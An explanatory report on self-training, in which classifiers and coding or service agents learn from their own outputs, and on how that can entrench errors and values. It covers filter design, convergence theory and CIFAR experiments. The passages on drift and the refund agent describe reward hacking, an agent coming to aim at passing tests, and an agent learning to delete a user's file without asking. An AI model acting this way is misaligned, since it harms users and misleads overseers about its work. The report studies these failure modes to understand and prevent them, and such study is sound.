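# How self-training on its own trajectories can entrench an agent's errors and values

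## What it means for an agent to train on its own output

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on output that it or an earlier version of it produced. It began as a way to save on human labelling. People label a few examples, a program learns from them, and the program then labels the rest. Developers of language models now use the same procedure to teach models to reason, write programs and operate other software. It appeals to them because a model can generate training material much faster and more cheaply than people can write it. The danger is that training also puts the mistakes and odd habits in the output back into the model.

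In self-training, the model produces outputs, a filter selects some of them, and the model trains on the selection. This cycle then repeats, and each pass is called a round.

### The loop, for a classifier and for an agent

Suppose an engineer is building a program to recognise handwritten digits, and has 600 images labelled by people and 60,000 without labels. She trains a classifier on the 600, then runs it on the rest. For each image, it outputs a digit and a confidence level. She adds the guesses above some confidence threshold, say 95%, to the training set as though a person had supplied them. These guesses are called pseudo-labels because, as *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) explains, they are only "pseudo-correct" compared with the true labels. She then trains a new classifier on the enlarged set and runs it on the remaining images.

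Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Self-Training*, explain why the filter has to leave some images without pseudo-labels. If every image received one in the first round, the retrained classifier would perform just as the first one did. The threshold is a compromise because a low one lets in many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that is itself based on a small labelled sample.

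Suppose the first classifier mistakes sevens with a crossbar for fours, with 97% confidence. Those images pass the filter and enter the next round's training set labeled as fours, and the new classifier learns the mistake as if the labels were correct. No step in the loop compares a pseudo-label with the real digit. Machine-learning researchers call this growing confidence in wrong predictions confirmation bias.

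In this field, an agent is a language model that acts through software over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and looking at the results. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome. To self-train a coding agent, developers give it several thousand bug reports, each with a test suite that someone else wrote, and let it try each one several times. A filter runs the tests and discards the attempts that fail. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the remaining attempts, and the fine-tuned model produces the next batch.

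*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on agents that answer weather questions by writing and running code, gives the full rules of one such filter. A run qualifies if its answer earns full credit from an automatic verifier, the agent called the tool that the question required, and the infrastructure did not fail. Runs in which the agent repaired its own faulty code still count. The filter keeps at most two runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Of the two models, the one with 4 billion parameters earned full credit in 31.7% of its runs, and the one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%.

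A filter on a classifier's output checks a single label, but an agent's output may run to thousands of words, and the filter often checks only the end. *ActICL* (2026), which trains agents to gather their own examples before answering, computes the training loss over every token the model newly generated, excluding prompts and tool outputs. Such training therefore reinforces the plan, the phrasing and any shortcuts in a successful run along with the answer.

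### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work is from signal detection. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern. The machine converged to the optimal detector if a teacher told it when the pattern was present. Scudder then had the machine use "its own output" instead of the teacher, and it no longer converged to the optimum, though in any practical case it did almost as well.

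Thirty years later, in 1995, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* applied the loop to ambiguous words. His main example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in his text. He used the neighbouring word "life" to label 82 cases and "manufacturing" to label 106, leaving 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on these seed cases learned further cues, such as "animal" and "equipment", labelled the cases it was sure of, and was retrained with the new labels. Over twelve words, the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled text. The loop could also remove labels when later evidence weakened them. Even so, Yarowsky warned that some strong cues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", and he randomly varied the threshold for accepting labels to help correct this.

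*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the method to deep learning for images, according to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024). Lee treated the class the network rated most probable for each unlabelled digit as the true label. He gave these pseudo-labels zero weight early in training and raised it slowly, so that the network would not learn from its poor early predictions. With 600 human labels, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee also showed that the method directly pushes the network towards confident predictions, and a measure of its uncertainty on the unlabelled images fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067. Accuracy rose along with confidence in this experiment, but the method applies the same pressure when a pseudo-label is wrong.

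When self-training was applied to language models, the outputs were longer and, at first, the filter was better. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model of 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning for thousands of multiple-choice questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process. For questions the model got wrong, they showed it the answer, had it reason towards that answer, and trained on the result as though it had received no hint. The model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense. A model thirty times its size, which other researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%.

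The answer key in this experiment covers only the final answers, not the reasoning. Each question had five options, so a blind guess succeeds one time in five, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer goes into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues trained the original model afresh on the newest data in every round. Under continual training, where each round starts from the previous round's weights, a fault can persist in the weights as well as in the data.

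### How common the practice is

By 2026 it was common for agents to learn from their own runs. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), an account of training a production coding agent, calls outcome-driven training of agents "now mainstream", and *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional tasks, counts learning from the outcomes of an agent's own interactions as one of the main approaches. The scale varies. In *ActICL* each model learned from about 4,000 of its own correct trajectories. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents, was retrained from a clean checkpoint on about a million reasoning examples collected from a partly trained version. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for operating graphical interfaces that trains on batches of its own multi-step attempts while further attempts are still running. These reports show that the practice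 is established, but not what share of commercial models depends on it.

Some neighbouring methods fall outside the definition. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-9B learned from 40,820 successful runs by a different model, Kimi K3, so it did not train on its own mistakes. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) includes a hybrid in which the student produces the trajectories and a separately trained teacher of the same size guides the learning. The "self" in self-training refers to who produced the outputs, and an outside party may still check them. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) likewise allow outside verifiers under their broader term, self-improvement, as long as the loop runs without continuing human correction.

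### Where the filter's signal comes from

Much of what happens in later rounds depends on the filter, and filters differ most in how independent their signal is of the model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training rewards by the evidence behind them, and a simplified version of that scheme is enough here.

The least independent signal is the model's own confidence, as with the threshold in the digit example. For language models, the reward can be the probability that the model assigned to the text it just wrote. A high probability shows that the text is typical of the model but doesn't prove that it is correct, so the method helps only where typical text also happens to be correct.

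When agreement is the training signal, the model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every attempt that gave it earns a reward. If five of eight attempts share the same wrong answer, those five earn the reward, and a correct answer among the other three earns nothing.

A model can also grade its own work in words. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes several responses, scores them, and trains on pairs of the best and worst. *DynaWeb* (2026) goes further by training a web-browsing agent on imagined web pages generated by a second learned model. The agent's reward comes from a model-based assessment of whether it completed the task. *DynaWeb* also mixes in real expert trajectories to keep training stable.

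An outside check is a signal of correctness that the model did not produce, such as an answer key, a test suite written by others, or a program that verifies proofs. It keeps the model from being the only judge of its own output, but it can still be a poor check. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that incomplete tests can reward unintended behaviour, and that a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a badly translated statement. Working systems often combine signals. The filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* applied three criteria, one of which favoured questions on which the model's retained attempts agreed.

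Reinforcement learning fits the same description, with a filter that weights outputs where the simpler methods keep or drop them. In its basic form each output changes the model in proportion to

$$\hat{A}\;\nabla \log \pi(\text{output}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that output, the gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that would raise it, and $\hat{A}$ is how far the reward exceeded a baseline. Zelikman and colleagues note that keeping only correct answers approximates the case in which the weight is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used method called GRPO takes a group of attempts at one task and sets $\hat{A}$ to each reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts in eight pass the tests, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Failures then push the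 model away from what it did, where rejection would simply have ignored them.

### Errors, values, drift and entrenchment

An error is an output that is wrong by a standard outside the model, such as the true digit or a program's intended behaviour. A value is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes over others. Values are harder to identify than errors, which can be checked against the right answer. Researchers measure traits, which are tendencies in a model's outputs such as deferring to the user, and infer a value only from traits that hold across many situations.

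A correct outside check removes the errors it can detect, but its effect on values depends on what else the successful runs have in common. For example, a coding agent might fix the same bug in two runs, asking before it deletes a user's file in one and deleting it without asking in the other. Both runs correctly pass the tests because both programs work. If runs with fewer turns are also preferred, as in *Zephyrus-R1*, the run without the question ranks higher. Over many rounds, the agent may stop asking, even though the test results were always correct and nobody intended to train that behavior.

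Drift is a change in behaviour or objectives, over training or use, that nobody intended. Behaviour drifts when a trait becomes more or less common in some situations, as when an agent starts to write longer comments in its code. Objectives drift when the agent's choices, taken together, tend to bring about something different than before. A drift in objectives can be invisible for a while. An agent that once worked towards sound software may come to work towards passing tests, and its behaviour will look much the same as long as the tests are good.

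A fault is entrenched when it has become harder to correct than it was at the start. For example, fixing it might take fifty true labels in the first round and five thousand by the tenth. A fault can become entrenched without drift. The classifier that misreads crossed sevens may misread exactly as many in round ten as in round one, but with more confidence and with thousands of its own labels supporting the error. An agent's tone can also drift a long way without becoming entrenched, if an afternoon of retraining is enough to restore it.

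### A hard case: the agent that gives refunds

These distinctions can be difficult to apply. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that began to favour refunds after it received a high rating for refunding one unreasonable request. The agent consulted stored records of past conversations, and its weights did not change. The same difficulty would arise if developers had fine-tuned a model on its best-rated conversations, because customers' ratings are independent of the model but do not measure whether a refund was right.

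The agent may hold a false belief, or it may have acquired a new aim, and the terms Shao and colleagues use support both readings. They call what the agent learned a "flawed heuristic", which suggests a mistake, and they class the behaviour as "deployment-time reward hacking", which suggests the pursuit of ratings. The belief that refunds bring high ratings is probably true, so if the agent holds a false belief, it must be a different one, for instance that these refunds serve the shop. An agent that aims at ratings needs no false belief to behave this way. Refunding may also have become a habit that no longer depends on such a belief or aim.

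All of these readings predict that the agent will give more refunds, so we can't tell which is correct by observing that it does. To distinguish them, we have to change something for which they predict different results.

| Change in the situation | Falsely believes that refunds serve the shop | Aims at high ratings | Refunds from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees reliable accounts showing that such refunds harm the shop | Stops | Continues | Continues |
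| The agent learns that customers no longer give ratings | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| A forbidden discount code would also raise ratings | Does not use it | Uses it | Does not use it |

The first test has a weakness, because an agent trained to follow instructions may treat the accounts as an order and stop giving refunds for that reason, whatever it was pursuing. So the tester should also look at favours that the accounts do not mention, such as waived fees. If the agent stops giving refunds but waives more fees wherever a rating is at stake, the correction did not change its aim.

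The absence of unsafe behaviour when the models had no stored records doesn't settle whether a belief or a value explains it. A model that had favoured high ratings all along would show the same pattern, because the records would have taught it, accurately, how to get them. An apparently new aim may therefore be an old one that the model has learned how to pursue. A language model also may not fit either column of the table consistently. It could act like the first under one wording and like the second under another, in which case the term "value" applies only as far as the pattern holds across situations.

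The remedy depends on whether the agent is mistaken about what refunds do for the shop or is aiming at ratings. Accurate information about refunds will correct the mistake. An agent that aims at ratings has no such mistake to correct, and more accurate information about customers will make it better at getting high ratings.

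## Theory: when repeated self-labelling corrects errors and when it fixes them in place

Whether self-training removes a mistake or strengthens it depends largely on how often the model makes that mistake before training starts. A small calculation shows why.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability $p$. In each round the model answers five times and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. After enough repetitions, the retrained model gives the right answer as often as the majority did. The majority is right when at least three of the five answers are right, so the new probability is

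$$p' = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

Suppose a test has 100 questions. At the start, the model has a 0.6 probability of answering correctly on each of 60 questions (the "mostly right" ones) and a 0.4 probability on each of the other 40 (the "mostly wrong" ones).

| Round | Probability of the right answer, mostly right questions | Probability of the right answer, mostly wrong questions | Mean accuracy |
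|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.0% |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 60.0% |

Mean accuracy rises by eight points, but the model now almost never gets the 40 mostly wrong questions right, whereas it used to get each one right two times in five. A developer who watched only the mean would miss this loss and call the training a success. The developer couldn't detect it from the model's answers alone either, because they split 60 to 40 on every question at the start and 95 to 5 after three rounds, whichever answer is right.

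The errors have also become entrenched, so a share of true labels that would have corrected them at the start is no longer enough after four rounds. Suppose a developer takes 15% of the labels in each round from a correct answer key and the rest from the majority vote. If she does this from the start, the probability of a correct answer on a question the model mostly gets wrong rises through 0.42, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.57, and then towards 1. If she waits until after round 4, it rises to about 0.20 and stops there.

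The example leaves out several things. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with much less than half of the samples, as long as the wrong ones are scattered. Each step of real training also moves the model only part of the way towards the majority answer. Most importantly, the example ignores transfer between questions. Training a real model on one question changes the weights it uses for all the others. Training on the 60 mostly right questions might teach the model a method that also solves the other 40, or training on wrong answers to the 40 might make it worse at the 60.

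*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) points out how harmful transfer can become. An agreement reward favours consistency regardless of correctness, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. The model in the worked example keeps its 60 right answers, but a model that has learned to answer "A" to everything gets full reward however few of the correct answers are "A". Some language models trained with this kind of reward did collapse into something similar.

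### Rewarding the answer the model already prefers

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove a general form of the result for reinforcement learning in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. With an agreement reward of 1 for each matching answer, the probability of the answer the model already favours converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. In the proof, answers that earn no reward drop out of the update, so every step raises the favoured answer's log-probability, which cannot exceed zero. The steps shrink to nothing only as the probability approaches 1, so it cannot level off at a lower value.

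The proof treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer to each question, which rules out transfer between questions. It also assumes that the majority answer among the samples is always the model's most probable answer. But if there are two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time, the other will be the majority among five samples 32% of the time. The more probable answer still gains on average, but when the two are nearly tied, chance in the first few batches can decide which one takes over.

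Another assumption is that nothing holds the model near its starting point. Developers usually include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, an answer that starts at 0.6 ends at

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{1/\lambda}}{0.6\,e^{1/\lambda}+0.4}.$$

This comes to 0.80 for $\lambda = 1$ and more than 0.9999 for $\lambda = 0.1$, so even a strong penalty leaves the same answer most probable. Zhang and colleagues trained with a penalty weight of 0.0001 and Shafayat and colleagues with 0.001, so the penalty did little to slow either model.

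This damage may be hard to undo. Even when a reward ranks the good answer highest, Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the training time grows in inverse proportion to that answer's starting probability. For the mostly wrong questions, the fall in that probability from 0.4 to 0.001 raises the bound nearly 400-fold.

So far, the model's favourite has been the answer it gives most often. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for longer outputs, choosing the most likely token at each step can produce a different answer. Suppose 60% of a model's responses open with "Since" and then split evenly among ten continuations, so that each complete response has a probability of 6%. The other 40% open with "Let", and 90% of those continue in the same way, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely next token produces one of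 the 6% responses instead of the 36% one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use "sharpening" to mean training that moves a model towards the responses it scores highest itself. In the case they analyse, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can take an enormous search. Self-training can therefore improve a model without adding any information, by training it to directly produce responses that were hard to find by search.

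For this to work, the model has to produce its most probable response often enough for the filter to select it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^\star$ is the most probable response to the prompt $x$ and the average runs over prompts. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. They prove that fine-tuning on the highest-scoring samples reaches a sharpened model with a number of samples proportional to the coefficient. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs about that many. When coverage is poor, the best response never turns up and the model learns from a worse one. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can sometimes get round this limit.

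Neither theorem requires the most probable response to be correct. Whether more probable responses tend to be correct is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues give some evidence that they do. When one small model, Phi3.5-Mini, solved mathematics problems, its correct solutions were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing the likeliest next token. But when the most probable response to a question is wrong, the same theorems guarantee convergence on that response. Users can be affected before training converges, because once a response has a probability above one half, a model that always chooses the likeliest next token will give that response every time.

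Instead of relying on probability, a model can judge its own answers, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that shows whether the judgements are any use. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the model's answers after it has filtered them by its own scores, minus their accuracy before. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of both, the gap is zero and training on the accepted answers teaches nothing about correctness. Each round then improves accuracy by at least

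$$\text{gap} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in accuracy between the retrained model and the filtered answers it was meant to imitate.

Song and colleagues estimated the gap from 128 answers per question on two sets of mathematics problems. For the weakest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every scoring method, even though these models could solve some of the problems. Today's agents are far more capable than these models, so the results from repeated rounds matter more now. The gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capability, and the answers became less varied. When a different model checked the answers, the gap was larger if the checker was more capable.

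Errors can remain when the gap is zero. In the worked example, the gap corresponds to the rise in mean accuracy. In round 1, accuracy rises by 8.3 points on the mostly right questions and falls by 8.3 points on the mostly wrong ones, which averages to a rise of 1.7 points over all questions. By round 5 the rise is practically zero and the model gets 40 questions wrong. Its judgements can't improve its accuracy any further because it now judges everything it writes to be correct.

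### How correct labels can overrule wrong ones

Transfer can also correct errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of how a classifier can improve on its own pseudo-labels. In the digit example from the introduction, a classifier mistook sevens with a crossbar for fours. Many of those sevens look much like sevens with a faint or missing crossbar, which the classifier labelled correctly. If training also penalises the new classifier for changing its answer when an image changes slightly, it has to treat the two groups alike. When the correctly labelled group is larger, the new classifier reaches the lowest training loss by overriding the wrong labels.

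To make this precise, Wei and colleagues call two images neighbours if small alterations, such as a slight crop or a little noise, can turn them into nearly the same picture. A class has expansion $c$ if every small enough set of its images has a neighbourhood at least $c$ times as large as the set. Neighbours must also rarely belong to different classes, and $\mu$ bounds how often an image can change class under the permitted alterations. If the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of every class and the expansion is above 3, the best classifier under their training objective satisfies

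$$\text{new error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{old error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With 10% of each class mislabelled, an expansion of 6 and $\mu$ of 0.1%, the error falls from 10% to at most 4.2%. At an expansion of 3, the first factor would be 1 and improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the new classifier kept too many of the old mistakes. Consistency would force it to make the same mistakes on neighbouring examples, most of which have correct pseudo-labels. It would then disagree with more pseudo-labels than a classifier that got everything right, so it could not have been the best fit.

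The correction can fail if any of these assumptions does not hold. If no chain of small changes linked crossed sevens to plain sevens, the crossed sevens would have only other mislabelled images as neighbours, and the mistake would survive. If the pseudo-labels were wrong for most of a class, consistency would spread the error to the images that had been labelled correctly. Without the consistency penalty, a flexible network could fit every pseudo-label, including the wrong ones. The theorem also covers only one round. Its condition concerns the worst class, but its conclusion concerns the average error, so a good first round does not guarantee that the condition still holds for the second.

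It is hard to check whether real data expand in this way, because the property concerns all possible images, not just those in a training set. Wei and colleagues used the possible outputs of an image generator as a stand-in for all images. They searched these outputs and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. For language, the natural neighbours of a question would be its rewordings, and a misconception that survives every rewording would be an island in this sense.

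Some mistakes come from a misleading cue rather than a confusing image. Suppose most sevens in the 600 labelled images are in blue ink, so the classifier relies partly on colour, but colour is unrelated to the digit in the 60,000 unlabelled images. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training can remove such a cue without new labels. Colour is noise in the unlabelled images, so using it moves some confident predictions back towards the boundary between the classes. Because self-training favours confident predictions, it trains the classifier to ignore colour.

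The result applies to linear classifiers with two classes. The classifier must start out fairly accurate on the new data, with substantial weight on the real signal and only a little on the cue. The real signal also has to fall into well-separated clusters, within which the classifier's confidence varies smoothly from high to low. Chen and colleagues show that self-training can strengthen the bias when these conditions don't hold. If the classifier uses only ink colour, putting more weight on colour makes every prediction more confident, so self-training increases that weight. The same can happen even to a classifier that is right and very confident about most images. Those images no longer affect training because the classifier can hardly become more confident about them, and the few uncertain ones then push the weight on colour up. Amini and colleagues describe a related theorem in which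 a linear classifier that starts close enough to the true boundary reaches it through self-training with fewer labelled examples than usual.

An initially accurate model can also become less accurate as the data changes. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier to sort portraits of American high-school seniors by gender. After training on labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935, it scored 98% on other photographs from those years and 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised the score on them only to 77%. Self-training on unlabelled photographs from the years in between, in chronological order and with a new round for each period, raised it to 84%.

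In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, if the data move less in each step than the classifier's margin, the distance it keeps between its boundary and the examples, most pseudo-labels remain right and the next classifier can adapt to the shift. A jump larger than the margin can make a perfect classifier wrong every time, and self-training then copies the wrong labels. Loss can also build up over many small steps. The guarantee allows the loss, which is never below the error rate, to at least double in every step, and they construct a case in which a loss of 1% grows to at least 32% over twelve shifts, even with unlimited unlabelled data. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves the analysis of the same procedure, so that growth is better read as a worst case than as a forecast.

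Kumar and colleagues also show why regularisation, here a limit on the size of the weights, matters. Without the limit, a linear classifier can fit its own pseudo-labels perfectly by multiplying all its weights by a large number. Its predictions, including the mistakes, stay the same, but their confidence scores rise. In the paper's experiments, removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on gradually rotating digits. Adding more unlabelled data did not close the gap.

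### When the labels are trajectories

All of these theorems take the questions or images as given. A mislabelled image stays in the collection, so a later round can still revise the label, as sometimes happened with Yarowsky's program. An agent's choices, however, determine what data it will have.

Suppose a coding agent can deal with a certain kind of bug by patching a function or by rewriting it. Patches work 50% of the time and rewrites 70%. The agent tries each once, and from then on uses whichever has the better record. There is a 15% chance ($0.5 \times 0.3$) that the patch works and the rewrite fails, which leaves patches with a 100% success rate and rewrites with 0%. As the agent goes on patching, the success rate for patches falls towards 50%, but it can never reach zero, so the agent never tries another rewrite. Over 1,000 bugs, it fixes about 200 fewer than it would have by always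 rewriting.

Statisticians call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, and they call the agent's rule greedy. Every test result in the example is correct, but the outside check fails to remove the error because the agent never again produces the evidence that would expose it. If the agent used 5% of its attempts on whichever option looked worse, it would try about five more rewrites over 100 bugs, and three or four of them should work. That would raise the recorded success rate for rewrites to around 58%, and the agent would switch to them. Afterwards, continued testing would lose the agent about one fix per 100 bugs.

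Language models sample their outputs at random, so training rarely eliminates an option completely, but the effect is similar. If the model attempts a rewrite 30% of the time, a batch of eight attempts contains at least one rewrite in 94% of cases. If training has cut that rate to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of batches contain one. Methods such as GRPO, which compare the attempts within a batch, cannot reward a rewrite that no attempt includes.

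Filtering on the final result also reinforces the bad steps inside a successful run, such as faulty code that the agent wrote and then repaired. These steps still become rarer if they lower the success rate, because they are then more common among failed runs than successful ones. Suppose an agent takes a careless step in 30% of its runs, and succeeds in 60% of those runs and 64% of the others. The careless step then appears in 28.7% of the runs that pass the filter. If the agent learns to match those runs, the step's frequency takes about 14 rounds to halve. A step that lowers the success rate a lot disappears quickly. If the tests don't detect the harm, as with the coding agent that deleted a file without asking, the filter does nothing to make the step rarer. Its frequency then changes by chance, or rises because the step tends to accompany something that does help. The Price equation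 from evolutionary biology describes this process.

Mistakes also compound over long runs. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that when a program learns by imitating an expert, its total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. One small error takes the program into a situation the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It spends about 11 steps off course on average in a run of 50 steps, and about 37 in a run of 100. If it could recover at once, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

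Self-training partly addresses this, because the agent's own runs contain the situations its mistakes lead to. Filtering for success removes some of this benefit, because it discards the runs in which the agent went off course and failed to recover. The agent therefore gets the least practice in the situations from which it cannot yet recover, unless developers also train on the failures or start some runs from those situations.

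### The conditions for correction and for entrenchment

The positive theorems give sufficient conditions for correction, so violating one removes a guarantee but does not prove that errors will persist. The evidence for entrenchment comes from the agreement-reward proof, the bandit and the failure cases that Chen and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues constructed. The conditions must also hold for each group of similar mistakes, because a good average can hide a group on which the model starts out mostly wrong.

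| What matters | Theory predicts correction when | Theory predicts entrenchment when |
|---|---|---|
| The model's starting answers | The right answer is already the most common | A wrong answer is the most common and the reward is for agreement |
| Similar examples | Most have correct labels and training enforces consistency | The mistakes form an island, or training can fit every wrong label |
| Misleading cues | The cue fails in the new data and the model relies on it only a little | The model relies mainly on the cue |
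| Change over time | Each shift is smaller than the classifier's margin and there are few of them | A shift exceeds the margin, or small losses multiply over many shifts |
| Options open to an agent | The agent keeps trying those that look worse | The agent stops trying an option after early bad luck |
| Steps inside a run | A bad step clearly lowers the measured success rate | The measured success rate is the same with or without the step |

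With an outside check, a model whose first answers are mostly wrong can still improve, because the check can reward a right answer that only a minority of samples give. At least one sample must contain that answer, so a check that works when introduced in the first round can fail if introduced in the fifth, when the model may no longer produce the answer. Making the same tests more accurate doesn't help with a careless step that has no effect on their results, so developers have to measure the harm it causes directly.

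## Experiments with image classifiers: how wrong labels grow confident, and which remedies helped

Theory gives conditions under which self-training corrects mistakes, but it seldom gives the size of the effect in a real network. Experiments on image classifiers measure that effect, and many of the most informative ones were run between 2017 and 2022. The usual test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and automobiles. Because every photograph has a true label, researchers could hide most of the labels, let a network assign pseudo-labels instead, and count how many were wrong, which a developer who self-trains because labels are scarce can't do.

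Most of these networks were tiny by current standards, with a few million parameters, and they started from random weights. Their error rates are now of historical interest, but the comparisons between methods are still useful because the best of them change only one part of the training loop.

### How sure a network becomes of its mistakes

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked a network's confidence in its wrong answers. They first trained a 13-layer network on only the labelled images for ten epochs (passes through the data). They then trained it on all the images, using its own predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones and updating them after each epoch. They set no confidence threshold, so the training included every unlabelled image. The pseudo-labels were "soft", so an image could count as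 80% dog and 20% cat. Soft labels worked better than assigning each image to a single class.

Training also included two penalties. One discouraged the network from predicting some classes much more often than others, because a network with poor early predictions can lower its loss by putting every image in the same class. The other discouraged predictions spread across several classes. The two penalties have to be balanced. When Arazo and colleagues used 500 labels and gave the first penalty a low weight and the second a high one, the error was 83.96%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

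To measure confirmation bias, they took the images that the network classified wrongly in epoch $t$ and computed

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log h_c(x_m),$$

where $M_t$ is the number of those images, $C$ is the number of classes, and $h_c(x_m)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x_m$. With ten classes, a wrong answer that spreads its probability evenly scores 2.3. One that puts 91% on a single wrong class and 1% on each of the others scores 4.2, and one that puts 99.91% on it scores 8.3.

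In plain self-training this number rose steeply. Part of the rise may occur because the network corrects its low-confidence mistakes first, which leaves the confident ones in the average. Comparing training methods avoids some of this problem. The methods that lowered $r_t$ also lowered the error, but not in proportion. Of the two best methods with 500 labels, one had an $r_t$ only slightly below the other's but made less than half as many errors.

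With 500 true labels, plain self-training ended with an error of 52.44%, while a network trained on those labels alone had an error of 43.64%. The pseudo-labels may have done more harm than good, but the second network also had stronger regularisation and more varied training images, and Arazo and colleagues scored it on a different set of photographs. A later comparison also favours using the labels alone, but has a similar flaw. With 250 labels, *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) reports an error of 49.78% for plain pseudo-labelling and about 40% for training on the labels alone with heavily distorted images.

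### Mixup and a steady supply of true labels

Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q.$$

Here $x_p$ and $x_q$ are the images, $y_p$ and $y_q$ are their labels, and $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is 0.7, the input might be a dog at 70% strength overlaid with a truck at 30%, and the target is 0.7 dog and 0.3 truck. A fully confident prediction is therefore wrong for most training images. Mixup also makes a bad pseudo-label harder to memorise, because a cat image with the pseudo-label "dog" appears in a different blend each time.

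The second remedy, called true-label anchoring in this report, was to put at least 16 true labels in every batch, the group of 100 images from which the network computes one update. With 500 true labels among some 45,000 training images, an ordinary batch contains about one. The pseudo-labels then outweigh the true labels by about 90 to one, and the network can reach a low loss by reproducing its own guesses. With 16 true labels per batch, the ratio is about five to one.

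The table gives the error on held-out images. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

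With 500 labels, anchoring alone reduces error by 17 points, mixup alone by 20, and the two together by 39, so each seems to help even when the other is in use. With 4,000 labels, anchoring alone makes little difference, probably because an ordinary batch already contains about nine true labels.

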